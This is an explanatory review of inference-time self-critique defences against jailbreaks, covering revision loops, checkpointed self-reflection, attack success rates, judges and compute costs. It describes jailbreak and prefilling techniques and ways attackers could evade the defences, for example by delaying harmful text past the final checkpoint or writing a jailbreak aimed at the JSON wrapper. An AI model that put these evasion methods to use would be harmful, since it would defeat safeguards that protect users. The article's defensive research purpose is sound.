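# Self-critique at inference time as a defence against harmful outputs, and how to set the number of rounds

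## What a round of self-critique is and what it costs

Language models trained as assistants learn to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or a guide to burglary, but users have found many ways around the refusals. Self-critique at inference time is a defence that leaves the trained model unchanged. While the model is answering, the software around it has the model check its own text for harm, then keeps the text, has the model rewrite it, or replaces it with a refusal. Each check takes computation. Researchers call computation used for answering test-time compute, or inference-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. Whoever runs the defence has to decide how many checks to run, since a second check usually removes less harm than the first and a tenth may remove none.

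### Why a compliant opening tends to continue

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding the software always picks the most probable token, and under sampling it draws one at random according to the probabilities. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is therefore a product:

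p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Ordinary decoding can't take back a token once the model has generated it. If an answer opens with "Sure, here's a detailed guide", the probability of every later token depends on those words, and a guide usually follows such words in the model's training text.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the safety-trained and untrained "base" versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When they forced the base models to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.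 Those few words reduced harmful answers nearly as much as safety training did. Along harmful answers, the trained and base models' token probabilities also differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

Their explanation is that neither stage of training gives the model practice at recovering. People who write example answers hardly ever write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, so a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the harmful continuations that would have lowered its score. A later paper, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), makes the same diagnosis of most current methods, citing a finding that refusals typically begin within the first 20 tokens.

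A jailbreak is an input built to make a model produce what its training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or a role, others translate it into a language that is rare in the training text, and others append a string of characters that a computer search has found to work. Many succeed by making the model likely to begin its answer by complying. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from them. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some companies have let their customers do it too. When Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. Further training helps to some extent. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reduced the average success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7%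 across several open models and five lengths of opening.

Self-critique looks for harm in the model's answer rather than in the request. A disguised request may reveal little, but a successful attack has to produce harmful content in the answer, where it can be read once the model has written 30 or 300 tokens. A check at that point does not depend on the answer having opened with a refusal.

### The loop

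The methods differ a good deal in detail, but they share a loop:

1. The model writes a draft, which may be a whole answer or only a stretch of one.
2. A critic delivers a verdict on whether the draft is harmful. The critic can be the same model under a new instruction, or a separate model.
3. The software acts on the verdict. It keeps the draft, has the model rewrite it, deletes the harmful part and resumes from an earlier point (backtracking), or substitutes a refusal.
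4. A stopping rule ends the process or sends the new text back to step 2.

Self-critique of whole answers comes from a training method, described by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in *Constitutional AI*, in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. The rewritten answer has the same form as the first, so the procedure can be repeated on it. Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, ran such a loop while the model was answering. A "cost model", a separate network trained to score text for harm, gives each answer a score, which is positive if the text is harmful. If the score is zero or below, the loop ends. Otherwise the main model writes a critique and a new answer, and the cost model scores again, up to a fixed maximum number of rounds. This is only partly self-critique, because the main model explains what is wrong with its answer after a separate network has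 detected the harm.

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) instead interrupts the model every 32 tokens. It gives the model an unfinished sentence about the text so far, to be completed with "harmless" or "harmful", and compares the probabilities of those two words. If "harmful" is more likely, the software backtracks to the last point that passed this check.

### Three things that go by the name of more compute

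Researchers describe all of these methods as using more test-time compute, but that term covers three quantities that need separate counts. A revision round is one critique of a finished answer followed by a rewrite. A checkpoint is one harm check on a partly written answer. The third quantity is the number of reasoning tokens, which a model trained to write out intermediate steps produces before it begins its answer. Phan and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o1 reasoning models by Zaremba and colleagues, in which more reasoning tokens often made attacks less successful. This reasoning need not include a judgement about harm, and it takes place before there is a draft to delete.

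Most of the confusion comes from the word "round", which papers use in different ways. In Kim and colleagues' work, four rounds means up to four critiques and four new answers, while in Phan and colleagues' work it means examining an unfinished text four times.

Suppose an answer is 300 tokens long. A revision round that writes a 100-token critique and a new 300-token answer adds 400 tokens, so k rounds bring the total to 300 + 400k. One round brings it to 700 tokens, and four bring it to 1,900, more than six times as many as the undefended answer. A checkpoint that only reads two word probabilities adds no generated tokens. A reasoning model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before the same answer generates 800 tokens in total.

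Checkpoints add computation because the model has to read the text it is judging. With a check every 32 tokens, a 300-token answer has room for nine, and if the software has the model read the answer from the start each time, the nine readings come to 32 + 64 + … + 288 = 1,440 tokens. Reading is much faster than writing because a model can process existing text in one parallel pass, while every new token needs its own pass. Even so, when Phan and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on summaries of harmless chats, the running time rose notably as they added checkpoints. Backtracking also adds computation. If the check at token 64 passes and the one at token 96 fails, the software discards 32 tokens and the model must write something else. But if the software stops a harmful answer at token 96 and replaces it with a brief refusal, this takes less computation than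 writing the full answer would have.

The average number of tokens that revision adds depends on how often it happens. In Kim and colleagues' tests with jailbreak prompts on Starling-LM-7B-alpha, an open model without dedicated safety training, the cost model classified 74.1% of first drafts as harmful and 2.0% of answers as harmful after one revision round. At those rates, the loop in the example, with a maximum of two rounds, adds an average of 400 × (0.741 + 0.020), or about 304 generated tokens per answer, whereas two compulsory rounds would add 800. On ordinary traffic, where hardly any draft is harmful, most of the tokens added by revision would come from false alarms.

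### Attack success rate and who judges it

The usual yardstick for a defence is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that yield an output judged harmful. (Qi and colleagues keep that name for tests with an attack and call the same share the harmfulness rate when there is none.) Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it out for n requests with up to K answers to each:

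attack success rate = (1/n) · (number of requests for which at least one of the K answers counts as harmful)

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. A defence that holds the rate per attempt to 1% is therefore excellent against somebody who asks once but poor against somebody who keeps asking. Most published rates are for a single attempt.

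The other hidden variable is the judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded. The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, which counts any answer containing none of them as a success for the attacker. Other judges include classifiers trained for the purpose, general language models following written instructions, and human readers. Nguyen and colleagues applied several judges to attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. Translating requests into rare languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase list, but in 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Of the 50 Vicuna answers they examined, 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps the attacker.

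Better judges still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge, which breaks each request into sub-questions and scores them separately, agreed with the humans on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The weakest on the first set asks a language model for a single overall verdict. When it counted an attack as successful on the second set, which leaves out plain refusals and so keeps the harder cases, the human labels agreed only 64.7% of the time. Human labellers also disagree with each other. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts each labelled the same 700 answers and agreed on 93.43% of them. A difference of two or three percentage points between defences is therefore hard to trust unless the same judge scored both, and even then the judge's errors may favour one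 style of answer.

Self-critique is harder to evaluate when the same model selects drafts for revision and scores the results. Kim and colleagues use their cost model for both, so a harmful draft that it misses skips revision and is then counted as safe. By the cost model's scores, one revision round cut Starling-LM-7B-alpha's attack success rate from 0.741 to 0.020. A phrase list applied to the same outputs gave 0.546, which is almost certainly far too high, since a rewritten answer can offer a harmless alternative without apologising. The cost model misclassified 4.38% of examples in its own test data. The fall from 0.741 is much too large to be an artefact of such errors, but the exact figure of 0.020 is less reliable. That matters when deciding whether to stop, because at such low rates another round changes the result by only a fraction of a percentage point.

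### The cost to harmless requests

An assistant that replied "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but completely useless, as Bai and colleagues point out. Its attack success rate would be zero, so that rate needs to be reported alongside over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the defence refuses or whose answers it alters. Each extra check adds another chance of this error. If each checkpoint wrongly flagged harmless text 1% of the time, independently of the others, nine checkpoints would interrupt 8.6% of harmless answers. Real checks on one answer are not independent, so the true figure could be well below that and has to be measured.

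The available measurements are often indirect. Phan and colleagues report scores on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and chat summaries, which stay roughly level as checkpoints increase. These scores are reassuring about ordinary use, but they are weaker evidence about cases where a critic is most likely to go wrong, such as a nurse asking what dose is lethal or a novelist writing a murder. Phan and colleagues themselves name the flagging of benign text as a risk. Kim and colleagues measured the helpfulness of safe answers to jailbreak prompts, rather than of answers to benign requests.

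### The test sets

Five collections of prompts supply most of the numbers on self-critique for safety.

- HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) took from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. Phan and colleagues run it with a harmful opening already prefilled, which is why their undefended models start from such high rates.
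- AdvBench has 520 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, by the count in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024). Many are near-duplicates, and Nguyen and colleagues use a subset of 50 for that reason.
- StrongREJECT, which *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced, asks detailed forbidden questions with checkable answers and comes with a judge that scores how much useful information the attacker obtained.
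- JailbreakBench is an open benchmark for comparing attacks and defences under one fixed judge. *JailbreakBench* (2024) chose the open model Llama-3-70B for that role, after a rule-based judge had agreed with the reference labels only 56.0% of the time.
- RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentence openings from web text, which the model continues and a classifier scores for toxic language. It measures rudeness and abuse, where the other four measure help with something forbidden.

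## Critiquing and rewriting a finished answer

### A procedure for making training data

Researchers first used revision rounds to produce training examples. In 2022 Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without people labelling harmful answers. They started from a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to bait a model into harmful answers. One prompt is a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The software then appends a request to identify what is harmful in that answer, and the model writes a critique saying that breaking into somebody's network invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. The software next appends a request to rewrite the answer with all harmful content removed, and the model advises against the idea. The software pairs this new answer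 with the original prompt as a training example and drops the first answer and the critique.

Each pair of requests, one for a critique and one for a rewrite, is called a "principle". Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, some general and some about a particular kind of harm, and the software drew one at random for each round. The random draw was meant to add variety; using more principles did not raise harmlessness scores. The model sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a rewrite, so they put worked examples before the requests. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts and trained a new model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The new model answers directly, without critiquing and rewriting its answers.

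In that setting the developer runs each round once, and a bad rewrite is one poor example among many thousands. At inference the user waits for every round and receives the output of the last one. Small models can write poor revisions, as *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) found when it applied the whole training recipe to Llama 3-8B. Harmlessness improved by 40%, but helpfulness fell by 9% and the model showed signs of "model collapse", which is deterioration caused by training on its own output. The paper proposes having a more advanced model check the revisions before training.

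Bai and colleagues also tested whether the written critique was necessary. They had models of several sizes rewrite their answers directly, and scored rewrites made with and without a critique using a preference model, a network trained on human choices between answers. Rewrites that followed a critique scored as more harmless for smaller models, but only slightly more so for larger ones. In samples from their largest, 52-billion-parameter model, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewrites were generally less harmful than the first answers. The request to remove harmful content probably accounted for most of the improvement. Bai and colleagues kept the critique anyway, because it may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. But a defence that runs on live answers has to generate the critique each time. In the earlier example of a 300-token answer, leaving it out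 would save a quarter of the tokens that each round adds. The evidence for leaving it out is modest, however, because Bai and colleagues warn that preference scores are less reliable at the high end, where the larger models' rewrites lie.

### The same procedure as a defence

When Kim and colleagues moved the revision round from training to answering, they also changed it in several ways that affect how to read their results. In detail, their loop runs as follows:

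1. The model answers the prompt with no defence in place, in at most 128 tokens.
2. The cost model scores the answer. If the score is zero or below, the user receives the answer unchanged.
3. If the score is positive, the software shows the main model the prompt and the answer, describes them as a harmful conversation, and asks for a one-paragraph summary of the problems. It also supplies the critique's first words: "The problem with this response is that".
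4. The software shows the same exchange again, now with the critique, and asks for a new answer. The new answer has to start with a refusal that explains the risks, and then offer a harmless alternative.
5. The cost model scores the new answer, and the loop either ends or returns to step 3.

Models without much safety training may find nothing wrong with a harmful answer because it did what the user asked, so Kim and colleagues added the forced opening in step 3. This is the technique behind prefilling attacks, used here for defence. Once the critique has opened with those words, the model is likely to go on to name a problem rather than conclude that the answer was fine.

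Kim and colleagues tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-7b-chat had safety training, while Starling-LM-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta had been tuned mainly to be useful. Of the 619 jailbreak prompts, 392 combine seven templates with 56 harmful questions, seven hide abusive or harmful text inside a task such as translation or running code, and 220 came from automated searches. They sampled 25 answers to each of the seven hidden-text prompts and four to each of the others, for a total of 2,623 answers per model.

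For comparison they ran three defences that also need no training. In-Context Defense places examples of refusals in the prompt, and Self-Reminder surrounds the request with reminders to answer safely. SmoothLLM makes ten randomly altered copies of the prompt, answers each, and goes with the majority. The attack success rates, by the cost model's scores, were:

| Defence | Starling-LM-7B-alpha | Zephyr-7B-beta | Llama-2-7b-chat |
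|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 79.7% | 11.9% |
| In-Context Defense | 55.0% | 63.3% | 0.6% |
| Self-Reminder | 48.8% | 64.4% | 2.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 47.9% | 48.7% | 10.4% |
| One revision round | 2.0% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| One round, exchange shown as code | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| One round, exchange shown as JSON | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

On the two models without dedicated safety training, the best competing defence let through about 48% of attacks, while one revision round let through 2.0% and 5.3%. The choice of defence matters much less on Llama-2, where putting a few examples in the prompt already cut the rate to 0.6%.

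The comparison favours the revision loop, which uses the cost model on every answer, while the other three methods work without it. A fairer baseline would use the cost model too, and replace any answer that scores above zero with a fixed polite refusal. As long as the cost model scores that refusal as safe, the measured attack success rate would be zero, and the main model would not have to generate a critique or rewrite. The advantage of revision over this baseline is that the user gets a better reply.

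Kim and colleagues used another trained network to score the helpfulness of safe answers. Starling's rewritten answers averaged 4.175, compared with 4.469 for its answers that were safe without any defence and 2.434 for its safe answers under Self-Reminder. Zephyr's rewritten answers averaged 5.442, above the 5.010 of its undefended safe answers. The averages cover different prompts, because every rewritten answer comes from an attack that had worked at first. GPT-4 preferred Starling's rewritten answers to Llama-2's, or called a tie, in nearly 78% of cases. Three human raters made similar comparisons but hardly agreed with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and Kim and colleagues judged the result unreliable.

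A helpful reply to a jailbreak has limited value. Revision would be most valuable after a false alarm, when someone with an innocent question gets a slightly altered answer instead of a refusal. But step 4 requires the model to start with a refusal whatever the question was, which removes most of that advantage.

### When the rewrite follows the jailbreak

Most of the loop's failures occurred at the rewrite. In Kim and colleagues' example, the jailbreak tells the model to start with "Absolutely! Here's" and then asks how to make a bomb. The model correctly notes in its critique that making bombs is illegal and that people can use them for terrorism. But the request for a rewrite has to include the original prompt, so it contains both the software's instructions and the attacker's. The model follows the attacker's and begins with "Absolutely! Here's" again. After those words, a recipe is again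 the likely continuation, even with the critique just above it.

Their remedy is to present the old exchange as data. The software puts the prompt and the answer into JSON, a format that stores text in labelled fields, or assigns them to two variables in a snippet of Python. In the JSON version, the jailbreak appears word for word in a field called "Question". Text in that position is usually data to be processed rather than a command, which is presumably why the model is less inclined to follow it. Kim and colleagues borrowed the idea from attackers, who wrap harmful text in JSON or code so that the model attends to an outer task, such as translating the text. The defence uses the rewrite as the outer task.

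The JSON wrapper reduced the number of answers that still scored as harmful after one round from about 139 to 47 out of 2,623 for Zephyr, and from about 52 to 13 for Starling. It adds only a few tokens to the model's input, and on Zephyr one round with it did as well as four rounds without it. It also made the rewritten answers somewhat less helpful, with the average helpfulness score falling from 4.175 to 3.893 on Starling and from 5.442 to 5.093 on Zephyr.

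The improvement appears in both models and with both formats, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The attention explanation is plausible but untested. Kim and colleagues tried only two formats, and they took their attacks from published collections and standard search methods, none of them aimed at the wrapper. An attacker who knew about the wrapper could write a jailbreak addressed to a model reading a JSON field.

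### One model as gate, stopping test and grader

In this experiment the cost model is the gate that admits answers to the loop, the test that ends the loop and the grader of the result. The loop therefore works directly on the number by which Kim and colleagues judge it. That number can't go up, however badly the model rewrites, because the software never touches an answer that has passed and gives each failed one another chance. In symbols:

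measured rate after a round = measured rate before it × share of rewrites that score above zero

About 2.7% of Starling's rewrites failed (0.741 × 0.027 ≈ 0.020), as did about 6.6% of Zephyr's. A second try alone explains little of the fall. If the software had drawn a fresh answer without a critique, and fresh answers failed as often as first ones, Starling's rate would have fallen to 0.741 × 0.741, or about 55%, compared with about 2% after rewriting.

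The remaining 2.0% is less certain, because the cost model misses some harmful drafts. If it missed 5% of them and never raised a false alarm, 741 flagged drafts in every thousand would mean 780 harmful ones, and 39 would reach the user unrevised. Adding the 20 that revision failed to fix would bring the true attack success rate to about 5.9%, almost three times the reported rate.

Two details of the set-up make the error harder to estimate. Kim and colleagues gave the cost model only the answer, because it had scored some safe answers as harmful when the jailbreak was included. The model normally scores a prompt and an answer together, so its published accuracy may not apply to answers alone. The software also cut off every answer at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so a rewrite that began with a refusal but complied after that point would have counted as safe.

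A separate classifier that catches most harmful answers is still a useful defence, and later designs use one openly. But the experiment provides little evidence about self-critique in the strict sense, because the main model never has to detect a problem itself.

### Revision by newer models, under other judges

Kim and colleagues published a workshop version of their paper in 2025 with the same three models and the same results, so it is not a replication. Other researchers have since tested critique and revision with different models and separate graders, and their results are more mixed.

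*MetaSC* (Gallego, 2025) removed the gate, so every answer goes through one critique and one rewrite, and a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, only grades the result. Gallego ran 52 attacks that combine harmful requests with role-play templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answered 4% of them safely with a plain safety instruction in the prompt and no revision, and 35% with revision, so about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. The safe share rose from 12% to 93% for SOLAR-10.7B and from 81% to 97% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-405B, but only from 38% to 52% for the 8-billion-parameter Hermes. With 52 attacks, each one counts for almost two percentage points, but differences this large don't depend on one or two cases.

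Gallego's main proposal is to have another model, usually GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the critique's criterion after each test case to make the next critique more thorough. On the 405-billion-parameter Hermes, the criterion began as "Safety and harmless" and, ten steps later, required the model to reject any action that breaks the law or endangers people. For Mistral-7B, adapting the criterion raised the share of safe answers from 35% to 88%. Each answer went through the same number of critiques and rewrites, but the new criterion was a third short text to generate after each one. Vague instructions explained most of the apparent inability to revise. On a broader set of safety tasks, such as keeping a secret or explaining what is controversial in a text, revision with a fixed criterion raised the average rating only from 4.17 to 4.26 out of 5, while revision with the adapted criterion raised it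 to 4.46.

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, examined where the process fails when the model is not told that its answer is harmful. They suppressed refusals in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing a single direction from their internal activations, a technique called abliteration. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, critiqued its answers and rewrote them. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 mostly failed at the critique because they did not identify the harm, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama-3.1 often identified the problem but then kept the harmful content and added warnings. A reasoning model built by training Llama-3.1 on DeepSeek-R1's output reduced harm the most and removed it completely in several categories, though it too sometimes missed the harm or kept harmful content after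 identifying it.

The first of these failures could hardly occur in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the cost model detects the harm and the forced opening makes the critique name some. The second could occur, but a grader may well miss it when an answer opens with a refusal and lists warnings. Abliteration probably makes the critique look worse than it would be in an ordinary model. It lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, while the Llama-based models lost less than one percentage point.

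A model can also judge which of its own answers need revision, which avoids both revising every answer and running a second model. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model rate its answer from 1 to 5 on each of a list of principles, and request a critique and rewrite only if some rating is below 3. This saves computation and protects good answers from needless rewriting, which can make them worse. They report that the method reached similar results with two to five times fewer tokens than simple adaptations of earlier self-correction methods. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral models and mainly measured whether answers kept to the stated principles, so their results provide less evidence about deliberate attacks. *SafeBehavior* (2025) gives each answer a harm score and has the model rewrite only those in an uncertain middle range, where accepting or rejecting the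 answer outright would be hard to justify.

The largest recent test of the original procedure is by Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*. They ran four rounds of it at inference on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL-30B, with no gate, and had GPT-5 judge the results. Gemini had withstood older collections of openly harmful requests in manual tests, so they drew 1,000 prompts from a set with better-disguised ones. They also tried a variant with a single round. In this one, a classifier assigns the prompt to one of five themes, such as fraud or violence, and the critique has to check the answer against the relevant articles of the French penal code. The shares of harmful answers, by GPT-5's judgement, and the average time per prompt were:

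| Model | First answer | Four standard rounds | One round with legal articles | Time, four rounds / one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 101 s / 44 s |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 71 s / 32 s |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 151 s / 48 s |

Revision still helps on models newer than Starling and Zephyr, but it leaves far more harm behind than Kim and colleagues found. After four rounds, Gemini's rate of harmful answers was nearly a quarter of its original level and Mistral's was more than a third, whereas Starling's was less than 3% of its original level after one round. The attacks, models and instructions all differ, so the independent judge alone can't explain the gap. The choice of judge does matter, though. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second judge, the remaining harm after four rounds was 19.2% for Gemini and Qwen and 42.8% for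 Mistral.

One round with a specific standard beat four with general ones on all three models, in less than half the time. This is perhaps the most useful result so far for deciding how many rounds to run, but the legal articles may not explain it. The instructions for the single-round variant also include a ban on anything that could encourage harm, "even in a fictional or creative context", and a direction to redirect the user politely. The rounds with general standards used the wording and examples of Bai and colleagues. Delage and colleagues also selected only prompts that fit the five legal themes, which favours a method built around those themes.

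Their test also doesn't establish how much usefulness users lose. The judge could mark down answers that were safe but useless, yet the score for every model and method was exactly 100% minus the percentage of harmful answers. Either no safe answer was useless enough to lose its mark, or the judge didn't assess usefulness. All the prompts were adversarial, so the test didn't measure over-refusal on ordinary requests.

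Revising a finished answer can work less well than intervening while the model writes, even when a strong outside model does the revising. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) gave GPT-4o a finished answer, the user's prompt and the image, and asked it to keep the answer if it was safe and otherwise rewrite it. One pass made the answers of two image-and-text models safer. The paper's own method, which steers the choice of tokens as the model writes, scored higher on safety and led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

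## Checking an answer while it is being written

If a critic checks only the finished answer, the model may write a lot of text that the software then discards, even though a harmful answer is often recognisable within its first few sentences. Phan and colleagues' method, Progressive Self-Reflection, reduces this waste by having the model check its draft every 32 tokens.

### The decision rule

After t tokens, the software puts the draft so far into a sentence that breaks off before its last word. The sentence opens with "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful. The text", continues with the draft, and stops at "is". The software then compares the model's probabilities for two possible next words:

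verdict = harmless, if p("harmless" | sentence) ≥ p("harmful" | sentence); otherwise harmful

Neither word has to be likely. If "harmless" gets 0.04 and "harmful" gets 0.03, with the remaining 0.93 spread over other words, the draft passes. The rule flags a draft only when p("harmful") is more than half of the sum of the two probabilities, so a tie also passes. An operator more worried about harm than false alarms could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3.

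The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The model writes 32 tokens.
2. The software puts the entire draft, from its first token, into the sentence and compares the two probabilities.
3. If the verdict is harmless, the software removes the sentence, records this point as the last accepted one, and lets the model continue.
4. If the verdict is harmful, the software deletes everything after the last accepted point. The model writes on from there, or the software substitutes a safe reply.
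5. The checks stop after a set number, N, or when the answer ends.

Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and the answer is 70 tokens long. (The probabilities in these two examples are invented.) By the check at token 32, the draft has advised letting the wax harden and scraping it off. "Harmless" gets a probability of 0.30 and "harmful" gets 0.01, so the model continues. The check at token 64 has the same result, and the model writes the last six tokens without another check.

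In another example, a jailbreak gets the model to comply with a request for a guide to shoplifting. The first 32 tokens are a cheerful opening and a remark about busy shops. The probability of "harmless" is 0.14 and that of "harmful" is 0.11, so the draft passes. By token 64 the draft covers how to avoid detection, and the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.35. The software deletes tokens 33 to 64, but the remaining draft still opens by promising a guide to shoplifting.

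### After a flag

The paper describes more than one response to a failed check. In the formal description, the model generates new text from the last accepted point, or the software falls back on a safe reply. In the comparison with separate safety models, Phan and colleagues count it as an advantage that generation can end as soon as the check detects harm. Their experiments used greedy decoding, under which a model that returns to the same 32 tokens will write the same next 32 and fail the same check, unless something changes on the second attempt. The software could switch to random sampling, refuse immediately, or keep the question about harm in the context while the model rewrites. The paper's illustration suggests the last option, because the question alone makes refusals more likely among the model's top continuations in that example.

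The paper also doesn't specify how often the model may retry, or whether a failed check uses up one of the N. Both matter because the model may need many attempts. If each new stretch passes independently with probability q, the model needs 1/q attempts on average. At q = 5%, that is 20 attempts, or 640 generated tokens to keep 32.

Retrying uses more compute, but the worse problem is that it gives the check more chances to miss a harmful answer. Suppose that after some compliant opening the model writes only harmful continuations, and the check misses 1% of them. Refusing after one failed attempt would let through 1% of such answers, but retrying without limit would let through a harmful answer every time, because the loop ends only when the check misses one. A small cap on retries, followed by a fixed refusal, avoids this.

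Going back only a short way also keeps most of the text that led to the failure. Phan and colleagues say their method produces the model's usual distribution over texts, with probability zero for any text that fails a check. Backtracking to the last checkpoint doesn't quite produce that distribution. For example, half of all first stretches might be refusals, after which everything passes, and the other half compliant openings that pass the first check but after which only 1% of continuations pass. If the software discarded each failed answer and started again from the beginning, about 99% of the surviving answers would be refusals (0.5 against 0.005). If it went back only to token 32, half of the answers would keep the compliant opening.

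### Where the question goes

While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every token it has read in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The stored results for a token depend on all the text before it and none of the text after it. The position of the question therefore determines how much of this work a checkpoint can reuse.

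If the question comes after the draft, the stored results for the draft remain valid, and the model only has to process the question, which is about 15 tokens long. Nine checks on a 300-token answer would then add about 135 tokens of processing. If the question comes first, every token of the draft has new text in front of it, so the stored results can't be reused. Processing the draft from the start at each of the nine checks takes the 1,440 tokens worked out earlier. Alternatively, the software can keep a second cache for the copy of the draft inside the sentence and add 32 tokens to it at a time. This reduces the total to roughly 300 tokens, but the second cache takes up memory.

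The formula in the paper by Phan and colleagues puts most of the question before the draft. Elsewhere they describe "appending" or injecting the question at intervals, which would put it after the draft. The paper doesn't specify one order, so it is unclear which one its running times apply to.

The position of the critique question may affect the critic's verdict as well as the amount of computation. If the question is added to the end of the conversation, the model still sees the user's request, including any jailbreak, whereas the formula taken literally shows it only the generated text. A jailbreak can mislead the critic, as it did Kim and colleagues' cost model. But the request can also reveal the harmful purpose of a draft that looks innocent.

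### What N counts

N is the number of checkpoints, counted from the start of the answer. In most of their experiments, Phan and colleagues spaced checkpoints 32 tokens apart and set N to 1, 2, 4 or 8, or removed the limit. With N = 1, the software checks the draft only at token 32, and with N = 8 it makes its last check at token 256. They capped answers at 512 tokens in the attack tests, which leaves room for 16 checks, and at 1,024 in the tests of ordinary usefulness, which leaves room for 32.

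A larger N therefore extends the checks further into the answer. Another revision round would review the same draft again, whereas each later check rereads the earlier text as part of a longer draft. The paper's introduction describes more frequent checks for riskier requests, but in the experiments with different values of N, the frequency stayed the same and only how far into the answer the checks continued changed.

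How far into a response a defence must keep checking depends on where the harm begins. When an attacker prefills a harmful opening, there is something to detect by token 32, and a single check reduced the attack success rate on HEx-PHI from 77.5% to 11.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attacks that make the model solve a puzzle or tell a story first may produce nothing harmful until much later. An attacker who knew that N was 8 could ask for a long, innocent introduction to try to push the harmful part past the last check at token 256. Removing the limit on N closes this gap, except for any text after the last multiple of 32 tokens. Phan and colleagues took their eight attack methods from a published library, and none targets the checkpoints.

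### How far apart to put the checks

Phan and colleagues chose a spacing of 32 tokens between checks after early experiments, then ran a grid search over five spacings (1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 tokens) and six limits on the number of checks (1, 4, 16, 64, 128 and no limit). For each combination they measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI and the running time on 100 chat summaries, averaged over five random seeds. They concluded that a spacing of 16 balanced safety and speed reasonably well, and better than their original setting. The comparison with the original setting is loose because 32 was not in the grid and the timings came from different hardware than the earlier ones.

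The search also varies two things at once, since the text that a given number of checks can cover depends on the spacing. For an answer of 512 tokens the arithmetic is:

| Spacing | Most checks that fit | Text covered by four checks | Tokens read if every check starts from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 4 tokens | 131,328 |
| 4 | 128 | 16 tokens | 33,024 |
| 16 | 32 | 64 tokens | 8,448 |
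| 32 | 16 | 128 tokens | 4,352 |
| 64 | 8 | 256 tokens | 2,304 |
| 256 | 2 | all 512 (only two fit) | 768 |

With a spacing of 1, four checks are finished before the model completes its first clause. With a spacing of 256, limits of 4, 16, 64 and 128 all result in the same two checks. Only 20 of the 30 combinations in the grid can behave differently on an answer of this length. A fair comparison of spacings therefore puts no limit on the number of checks.

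Wide spacing between checks lets the model write more harmful text before a check can stop it. With a check every 256 tokens, a user watching the model write the answer could read most of a page before the first check, and an answer shorter than 256 tokens would not be checked at all. Phan and colleagues suspect that wide spacing skips critical passages. Each check covers the draft from its first token, so a harmful passage can be missed only if it comes after the last check, or if it is brief and the model has since added enough harmless text to obscure it.

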